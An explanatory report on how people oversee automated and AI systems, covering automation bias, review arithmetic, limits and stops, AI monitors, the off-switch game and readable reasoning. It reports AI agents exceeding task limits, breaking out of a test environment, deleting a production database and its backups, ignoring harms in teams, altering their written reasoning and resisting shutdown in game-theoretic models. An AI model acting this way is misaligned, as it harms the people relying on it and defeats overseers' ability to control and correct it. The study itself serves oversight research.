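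Operators also lose the skills they need in an emergency. They have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal work, yet automation gives them less practice. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never learn the work in the same way. The control system can make matters worse by compensating for a fault until it no longer can, which hides the problem until it is severe. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training.

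The most fundamental problem is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This is a weak check if the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. Someone reviewing an AI agent's reports is busier than someone watching a dial, so the half-hour limit on attention may not apply directly. But the reviewer still has to check a more capable system, which gets harder as the system improves.

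Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it, makes this worse. People may fail to act because the machine gave no warning, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to attend to something else when a system nearly always works, and that people then grow careless after a long run without trouble.

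Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, compared this evidence with what governments expect of overseers. Of the 41 policy documents reviewed, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". An agency can easily get round a rule against solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often fails too. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges departed from risk scores more readily, but often to detain people the software had recommended for release, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

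Under the policies that called for meaningful oversight, people were supposed to be able to overrule the algorithm, understand it and consider all the relevant information. Green found little evidence that this works. Explanations can increase people's trust in an algorithm even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it. Requiring frequent overrides makes little sense either, because an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm so poor that people must keep correcting it.

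Green also argues that oversight policies make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

Some of the evidence is positive. Staff at a child welfare agency in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and in the stock-ordering experiment described earlier, people who made the final decision improved the result. Green also uses "oversight" only for human judgement on individual decisions, so the review is strong evidence against relying on case-by-case approval but provides much less evidence about people who oversee the rules.

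### Experiments with AI agents

Recent experiments suggest that agents have not made oversight easier. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. The participants could edit its plan, watch it work, take over the browser and read a record of every step.

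| Task | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out a family's saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the agent's record listed three added items, and the participant believed it, although the basket in the browser contained only two. The table shows that people with every formal means of control can still accept wrong results. It does not show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors.

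In a final study with 12 people, a redesigned display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations. Their accuracy hardly changed (0.18), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

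*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with programming. Its 36 participants worked with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made errors that caused visible failures, and sometimes made silent errors that passed the available checks. Participants easily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent errors while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, one said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well.

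These studies are small, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory alone. Professionals who know their own data and are held responsible for mistakes may do better. But both experiments found that people can be confident while missing errors, so an employer cannot tell whether oversight works by asking the overseers.

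### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Two government scandals show what can happen when officials are in charge only on paper. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid. Software compared the income people reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If someone did not supply payslips or other proof, the software could spread their annual income evenly over the year.

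Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging that A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each. The software would flag A$13,000 as undeclared income, and the agency would demand money back.

In 2021 a federal judge found that the Australian government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. Staff had previously investigated mismatches in income records, but the scheme removed most of that work and left recipients to prove they did not owe the money. Front-line workers who saw the fault could report it but not stop the scheme, so they lacked causal power.

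Senior officials did have that power, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that the proposal sent to cabinet left out the need to change the law. Senior officials failed the condition of fitting intentions, because the wish to save money outweighed the duty to deal with a known risk, and showing the clerks more information would not have fixed that.

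In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made them repay large sums. From 2013 it used a model that gave applications a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for review. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had scored highly. They could not tell a real warning from prejudice built into the model, so the condition of epistemic access was not met.

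The model was only part of the affair. The authority also demanded a whole year's benefit back for small mistakes, and the highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Even an official who fully understood the score would have had little power to make the penalty fair. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### The arithmetic of review

Even excellent reviewers could not read everything that a large system decides. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, a check takes two minutes, and a reviewer has six working hours (360 minutes). To check 1% of the decisions, an organisation needs

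1,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 / 360 ≈ 56 reviewers.

If one decision in 100,000 is harmful, the system makes ten harmful decisions a day. The table assumes that reviewers choose cases at random and recognise every harmful one they read.

| Share checked | Reviewers needed | Harmful decisions found |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,556 | 10 a day |
| 10% | 556 | 1 a day |
| 1% | 56 | 1 every ten days |
| 0.1% | 6 | 1 every 100 days |

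If reviewers check 1% of decisions, the system makes about 99 other harmful decisions for each one they find. People are also bad at spotting problems this rare. Each reviewer would read about 180 cases a day and see a harmful one about every 560 working days, or less than once in two years. If reviewers also wrongly objected to 1% of the harmless decisions, they would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real find, and their managers might well begin to ignore the reviewers' objections.

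### Overseeing rules, samples and exceptions

These numbers rule out careful approval of every case, but people can oversee a large system in other ways, such as examining the rule that produces its decisions. One person comparing Robodebt's averaging with a single casual worker's payslips could have seen the fault repeated in hundreds of thousands of letters. Green recommends a public version of this check. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public review and approval.

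Reviewing a sample of decisions is a good way to find common faults but a poor way to find rare ones. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, the 56 reviewers will see about ten cases of it a day. The chance that a day's sample of 10,000 decisions contains none is about one in 22,000 (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The reviewers still have to recognise the fault, but they get many chances, and correcting its cause protects everyone the fault would have affected later.

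Sending people only the exceptions lets them concentrate on difficult cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the software uses it, and otherwise a person chooses from the set. This has made the joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. In the example above, if software could place half of the harmful decisions in the 1% that people read, reviewers would see five harmful decisions a day instead of one every ten days. But software can give a wrong answer with high confidence, as the silent programming errors show, so an organisation also needs to check a random sample of the cases that the software did not flag.

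Baum and colleagues propose that people set an agent's rules in advance and inspect its work afterwards, but this can fail at each step. In their example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, the leader may write a bad rule, the software may translate it wrongly, the agent may break it, or the leader may miss the breach. Baum and colleagues hold that the leader must answer for the outcome even when not at fault, because the leader had the chance to take precautions.

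*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) objects that nobody can list everything a flexible agent might do, so advance testing will miss some failures and people need to supervise the agent while it works. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, finds that people need to steer the work beforehand, monitor it as it happens and audit it afterwards, and that each of these has limits. The two positions are compatible if organisations reserve live human supervision for actions they cannot undo, such as deleting the only copy of some data, and rely on rules and samples for the rest.

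Rules are easiest to oversee when people can read them. A rule that averages income is a single line of arithmetic that overseers can inspect. When a language model judges benefit claims, they can read its instructions but have to sample its decisions to learn how it applies them, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one they sampled.

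## Technical means of limiting, checking and stopping AI systems

Even a clear rule achieves little unless it is enforced. Engineers can enforce many rules in ordinary software outside the model, which works the same way however well or badly the agent reasons. They can restrict what an agent may do, how much it spends and how fast it acts. They can also delay its most serious actions, record what it does and stop it automatically. Banks and factories used all these methods long before AI agents existed, so engineers know a good deal about where the methods fail.

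### Permissions, limits and delays

A permission list sets out which tools and data an agent can use. The safest lists forbid anything not expressly allowed. This default seems to help even when it is only an instruction that no software enforces. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulated security tasks. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that the model often recognised the limits of its task and went beyond them anyway. It did this much less often when testers told it that anything not on the list was out of bounds.

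Permissions tend to widen over time, because people tire of approving an agent's repeated requests and eventually grant it permanent access. Permissions also limit the types of action an agent can take without checking whether each action is sensible, so an agent with permission to order paper can still order ten years' supply. Isolation, running an agent where it should not be able to reach outside systems, can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

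Limits on spending and speed put a ceiling on the damage from a faulty agent:

loss ≤ r × m × t

Here r is the number of payments the agent can make per hour, m is the largest payment it can make, and t is the number of hours before somebody notices the fault. With 20 payments an hour of up to $500 each, a fault that goes unnoticed for an eight-hour shift costs at most $80,000. Without the hourly limit, an agent that made one payment a second could lose $14.4 million in the same shift. Limits can also improve results in ordinary operation, as spending caps did in the Beer Game. But a company with 1,000 such agents running on the same faulty model could still lose $80 million in a shift, so it needs a company-wide limit as well as a cap on each agent.

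Rate limits do little to prevent serious damage from a single action, such as deleting a database or sending a large payment abroad. A delay is more useful for these actions. If staff have a 5% chance each hour of noticing a bad payment in the queue, holding payments for a day gives them a 71% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95²⁴). If nobody looks at the queue, the delay only postpones the loss. Storage systems often keep deleted files for 30 days so that they can be restored. Some decisions cannot wait, such as an order to balance a power grid, which is worthless an hour later.

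### Records and automatic stops

Records let people find out afterwards what an agent did and why it could do it. The software around the agent should write them, because the agent's own account can be wrong, as it was with the missing pizza. But records alone don't prevent failures. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, later found that 97 internal emails about an error had gone out before the market opened. The firm had not set these messages up as alerts, and the staff who received them did not act on them. The firm also had no control that would block orders once they exceeded a set amount of capital.

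An automatic stop halts a system when some measured quantity crosses a threshold, without waiting for anyone to read a message. The hard part is choosing the threshold. Suppose a company measures an agent's spending every hour, and normal spending follows a bell curve. A stop at three standard deviations from the average, in either direction, would halt a healthy agent about 24 times a year. At four standard deviations, false stops would fall to about one every two years, but a malfunctioning agent could do more damage before it was stopped. Real spending has more extreme hours than a bell curve would predict, so the true number of false stops would be higher. Staff who see many false stops will be tempted to turn the mechanism off.

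An automatic stop can only respond to what it measures. A spending limit, for example, would never stop an agent that rejects valid benefit claims at a steady rate while staying within its budget. Halting a system that people depend on can also do harm.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have the longest experience of governing machines that act too fast for people to watch. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (SEC and Commodity Futures Trading Commission, 2010) reconstructs what happened.

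At 2:32 p.m. a large fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program limited its sales to 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute, but had no limit on price or time. As prices fell, high-speed trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the limit that would have restrained the fund's program in a quiet market led it to sell faster in the panic.

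At 2:45:28 an automatic check at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from the shares' values moments before, some at a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled them. The cause of the crash is still disputed. American prosecutors later accused a trader in London of contributing to it with orders he never meant to fill.

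Regulators and exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares, and replaced them from 2013 with price bands. For most large companies, trades during the main part of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If trading does not move back inside the band within 15 seconds, the exchanges pause it for five minutes. Regulators also tightened the rules for the whole market. All trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and until the next day if it reaches 20%. The 7% pause was triggered four times in March 2020.

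Nobody could have approved or vetoed the trades of 6 May one at a time, and even the pause that ended the fall was too short for a committee discussion. People controlled the market by deciding beforehand when it should stop, and by changing the rule after seeing it work badly. They have had to keep learning since then, because on 24 August 2015 the new bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses in a single day, many in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders could not easily price a fund while some of the shares it held were paused, so pauses that made sense individually added to the confusion.

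Markets also have an advantage over most settings where AI agents work, because every trade passes through an exchange that can halt everyone at once and cancel the worst trades. AI purchasing agents that negotiate by email have no such central point unless companies or governments build one.

### AI that checks AI

Limits and stops catch what a simple program can measure. Judging whether a contract is sensible or a line of code is dangerous requires something closer to reading, and there is too much for people to read. Developers therefore also use AI to check AI. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to have one advanced agent review another's actions and written plans. A suspicious case can then trigger an automatic block or go to a person. The business news site Inc. Russia reports that AISI's leaders wrote to the British prime minister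 in November 2026 to warn that if AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, AI companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and the errors these miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

The value of a second check depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each of two AI monitors misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% (0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose they share a blind spot, a kind of harm that makes up 5% of cases and that neither ever detects. If m is each monitor's miss rate and b the size of the blind spot, the share that both miss is

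b + (m − b)² / (1 − b) = 0.05 + 0.05² / 0.95 ≈ 5.3%.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all, independent mistakes | Missed by all, shared blind spot of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

A third monitor of the same kind is therefore nearly useless. A company would gain more from a check that fails in different ways, such as a model from another developer, a conventional program that compares invoices with deliveries, or a person who reads a random sample. The company also has to count how often its monitors miss the same cases, because their separate test scores may not show this. Two monitors can each score 90% whether or not their misses overlap.

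Some evidence suggests that a model can share blind spots with the model it checks, although it doesn't measure the overlap directly. In an AISI security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). AISI warns that models of the same family may have similar blind spots. For a time, OpenAI asked AISI to process the model's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this made its evaluations less effective.

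A monitor does not have to be as capable as the agent it checks. An OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that a weak monitor was better at checking a strong agent when it had more computing time to reason. It also found that asking the agent follow-up questions and showing the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's answers improved monitoring further.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

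Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that agents working together often make each other's mistakes worse instead of catching them. The study compared a single agent with a team of nine running on the same model, with one project manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

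Nobody could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 patients, which brings the average cost to

(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445.

Each finished program showed how the agents had weighed missed cases against money. Teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single Mythos agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore cannot use tests of a single agent, or a team's results on a different task, to predict how a team will behave.

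Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they found one, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or treat it as another agent's job. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than teams. After the researchers adjusted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell by 84%, to 4 points. The adjustment shows that these behaviours are correlated with the gap, but not that they cause it. The link was less clear in the recommender task.

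Some obvious remedies did not work reliably. A group chat helped some teams but not others, and having agents review each other's work was ineffective on the sepsis task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and one programmer also became safety lead, with authority to change any file. These two measures seem to work differently. The safety lead restored the testing and fixing that single agents do, while the document hardly affected testing but made the agents' decisions more cautious.

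Adding an independent ethics lead raised the score of Claude Opus 4.1 teams above that of a single agent on ten consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. All the models in the study came from Anthropic, and another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour, so the results may not hold for teams of other developers' models. The results match a problem that Gaube and colleagues identified among human overseers, in which each assumes that someone else is checking. In both cases, adding reviewers does not remove the need to make one of them responsible for the whole.

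### The off-switch game

Every method so far assumes that a person can stop the agent when the other safeguards fail. A capable agent might have a reason to prevent this even if it doesn't fear death, because it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have an incentive to leave its off switch alone.

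In the game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that being switched off is worth 0.

- Acting alone is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
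- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always chooses correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The robot does best by waiting, because the person stops it in exactly the cases where the action would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm. Unlike a power failure, being switched off by the person then gives the robot information about what the person wants.

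People make mistakes, however. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, in good cases and bad ones alike, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Waiting is worth more than 4 only when the person's error rate, e, is below one third. It is worth 6.8 if the person errs 10% of the time, but only 2 if they decide by tossing a coin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They assume milder errors than the formula above does, with people mostly going wrong when little is at stake.

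The toddler example leads to the main objection, which is that a robot has less reason to wait as it becomes surer of what people want. If the probability that the action is good rises from 0.8 to 0.98, acting alone is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.8 − 10.2e. Waiting is then better only if the person errs less than 4% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes the same point, that a robot has less incentive to allow the switch if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows the person to be irrational. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that the robot may stop deferring once it thinks it has nothing left to learn from people.

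That would be acceptable if the robot were right, but its confidence may come from a design fault, as Ryan Carey pointed out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). Suppose the true probability is still 0.8, the robot wrongly believes it is 0.98, and the person errs 10% of the time. The robot calculates that acting alone is worth 9.4 and waiting about 8.8, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth 4 and waiting 6.8. The fault therefore removes the robot's incentive to respect the off switch, which exists mainly for faulty machines.

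Later work on corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, has further weakened the original result. The first version of the game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot can do better by avoiding shutdown even when the person is perfectly rational. For example, a port manager who lacks an agent's latest weather data may stop a ship for reasons that no longer apply. This lack of information affects the agent's incentives in the same way as a high error rate, and the gap in knowledge will probably grow as agents handle more information.

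Other researchers have tried to make agents accept shutdown whatever they believe about human values. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being switched off sooner and later, so that they would have no reason to give anything up to delay it. He and colleagues have trained agents to behave roughly like this in small simulated worlds, but these agents are far simpler than a system that runs a supply chain. Developers also train models directly to accept oversight, as Anthropic says it does with Claude. Carey recommends relying on weaker assumptions, such as that one small, carefully checked part of a system works. An automatic stop in separate software fits this approach because it does not depend on the agent concluding that people are worth listening to.

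The game also simplifies present-day models, which do not contain a table of probabilities and values that an engineer could set. It is most useful for showing that an agent would have a safe incentive to defer only if it were unsure of its goals for good reason and the person overseeing it made decisions that were better than chance by a wide enough margin. How good those decisions are depends on the overseer's time, knowledge and attention.

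### Readable reasoning

Overseers would make better decisions if they could see why an agent proposes an action. A log of actions shows which supplier an agent chose, but not whether it took account of its owner's reasons, such as not wanting to buy from firms that use forced labour. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI can read this text, known as the chain of thought.

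*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from rival AI companies, universities and AISI, called the chance to monitor models' written reasoning a unique but possibly fragile opportunity. It exists because models solve hard problems more easily when they can write down intermediate steps, much as people do with long multiplication. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Google DeepMind's safety team (gdmalignment, 2026), reported a tentative consensus in the industry that readable reasoning is worth preserving.

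A model's written reasoning is useful partly because it can contain information that a log of its actions would not. In a November study that Exame describes, OpenAI searched six models' reasoning for signs that they suspected they were being tested. On one test, the models wrote down this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real programming sessions OpenAI examined. A company that knows this can give less weight to good behaviour in the test.

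But a model's written reasoning is not a full account of what determined its decision. In 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later objected, according to Exame, that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had been judged unfaithful counted as faithful on their other measures.

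Giving a monitor more text can make it worse at catching violations. The share of violations that GPT-6.2 Astra missed rose from 19% to 51% when it could read GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning as well as the record of its actions. OpenAI has not explained why or published the number of records. A plausible explanation may make a monitor less likely to flag a violation, a danger that *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) also reports. In other experiments, however, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they had missed in the actions alone. A cautious operator could have one monitor judge the actions before another sees the explanation, and investigate if either flags a problem.

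Readable reasoning is also becoming less informative, because models have less need to write down their steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives AISI's results for mathematics problems that models had to solve without written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

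Models also have more control over the reasoning they write. Financial Express reports that, for passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or word fragments), GPT-5.5 altered its reasoning as instructed 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. AISI found that models still have difficulty sustaining this control over tens of thousands of words. These tests gave explicit instructions, so they measure whether models can alter their reasoning, not how often they do so in ordinary use.

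OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces both changes to the way developers improve models. Better initial training and some design changes strengthen reasoning without text, while later training with rewards or on text written by other models can increase control over the text. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures but concludes that models will get harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Similarly, AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

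A model can become better behaved and harder to monitor at the same time. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less, that the monitors missed more of its misbehavior, or both.

People overseeing AI systems do not yet have to rely only on reading a model's reasoning. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that existing methods largely work for today's systems. It lists actions, messages between agents and a model's internal activity as other things to monitor. The experts disagreed about whether monitoring actions would be enough to prevent harm. It is probably enough for an agent that reorders paper within a budget. But an agent that allocates a hospital's money could make reasonable-looking decisions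 for a year based on a bad reason, so people would lose a good deal of oversight if they could not read its reasoning.

Developers can still influence how much of a model's reasoning people can read. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind argue for keeping reasoning readable. According to Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate*, they suggest two options. One is to cap a model's "opaque serial depth", the number of computing steps it can take in sequence without writing anything readable. If a problem takes 100 such steps and the cap is 10, the model has to write down at least nine intermediate results. The other is to allow less transparent designs only if the developer shows that people can monitor them equally well.

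A cap guarantees that the model writes something, but not that the text is honest or complete. The second option addresses what overseers need, but it requires a reliable way to measure how well monitoring works, and AISI's results show how much such measurements depend on the test. Either option could also cost money. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power overall. A company that pays this cost alone gives its rivals an advantage, so readable reasoning may not last unless the leading developers all have to preserve it.

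## Whether people could take control back

An off switch or an automatic stop can halt an AI system, but somebody then has to do its work. An office can shut down its payroll agent in a second, but its 10,000 employees will still expect their wages on Friday. If nobody else can calculate the wages, the manager will probably switch the agent back on with its faults unfixed.

Whether people can afford a shutdown depends on two lengths of time. Let R be the time they need to get a replacement working, and T the time the organisation can wait before it suffers serious harm. They can afford the shutdown if

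R < T.

Suppose a supermarket chain uses software to order its stock. It keeps four days of stock, and its buyers could return to ordering by hand within two days, so it can switch the software off without running out. The software works so well that the chain cuts its stock to one day and lays off half its buyers. Returning to manual ordering would now take a week. The chain could still switch the software off, but its shelves would be empty for six days.

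### What outages show about dependence

Ordinary computer failures, whether or not AI caused them, are good evidence about both times because they make a system unavailable without warning.

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent customers a file of detection rules that used 21 inputs, but the program on their computers supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the program looked for the missing input in memory it should not have read, which crashed Windows. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* notes that these were under 1% of all Windows devices but included machines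 at hospitals and airlines.

Withdrawing the file did not help those machines, because many crashed again every time they started. In most cases a technician had to start the machine in a special mode and delete the file by hand. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 working years. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97% of its Windows installations were online again after nearly six days. That figure overstates the recovery, since it includes machines that never crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the disruption.

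Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, began to fail on the night of 19 October 2025. Several copies of a program keep the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database, up to date. One copy was running late and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* says that the automation could not repair this, so people had to.

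Engineers found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but full recovery took nearly 12 hours more. The program that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all, ran out of time and started again, so the work piled up. Engineers had no recovery procedure for this and tried several remedies before they limited new requests and restarted selected machines. Later, faulty health checks began taking healthy equipment out of service, and engineers had to turn off an automatic safeguard to stop this. *A single point of failure triggered the Amazon outage affecting millions* cites a count by the outage-tracking company Ookla of more than 17 million problem reports about 3,500 organisations.

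Some of the tools that AWS engineers needed for the repair depended on the failed database, so they had to fix the tools first. But servers that were already running kept working, and customers with a copy of their data in another region could use that copy. AWS then switched off the address program worldwide until it could correct the fault. It could operate without the program, at least for a while, because it still had people who understood what it did. The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter, mentions a press claim that the recovery was slow because experienced staff had left. This is plausible but hard to test from outside the company.

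AI agents have caused smaller outages. On 24 April 2026 a programming agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with its backups. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for arriving customers. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that systems were down for more than 30 hours. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. The backups gave little protection because the same command could delete them. A rental firm with a printed list of the week's bookings could have kept handing over cars.

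The length of an outage is a poor measure of its harm. The Decoder describes a *Financial Times* report that an AWS agent called Kiro caused a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 by deleting and recreating a system. Amazon blames badly configured permissions instead, and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region and brought no customer enquiries. The interruption lasted almost as long as the October failure but did less harm, because customers could wait half a day to see their spending.

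In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States led to fears of an AI attack. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) found no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. Most of the organisations blamed technical faults, often linked to software updates. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a router problem at one aviation authority site in Arkansas led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights. AI may have contributed indirectly, because models now find so many security flaws that companies have to install fixes faster and with less testing.

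A failure at Delta later that month had a milder effect. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that staff used "manual workarounds" to dispatch flights when the airline's automated weight and balance calculations failed. Flights through Atlanta still ran, though late. People can calculate weight and balance with a form and a calculator, but they can't reschedule thousands of crew members that way.

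### How dependence grows

Manual procedures go out of date when nobody uses them. A company that last used its paper order forms five years ago has probably changed its products, suppliers and account codes since then. Old instructions can mislead software as well as staff. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) links a failure of Amazon's shopping site to inaccurate advice that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. Amazon replied that only one of its recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI did not cause that incident.

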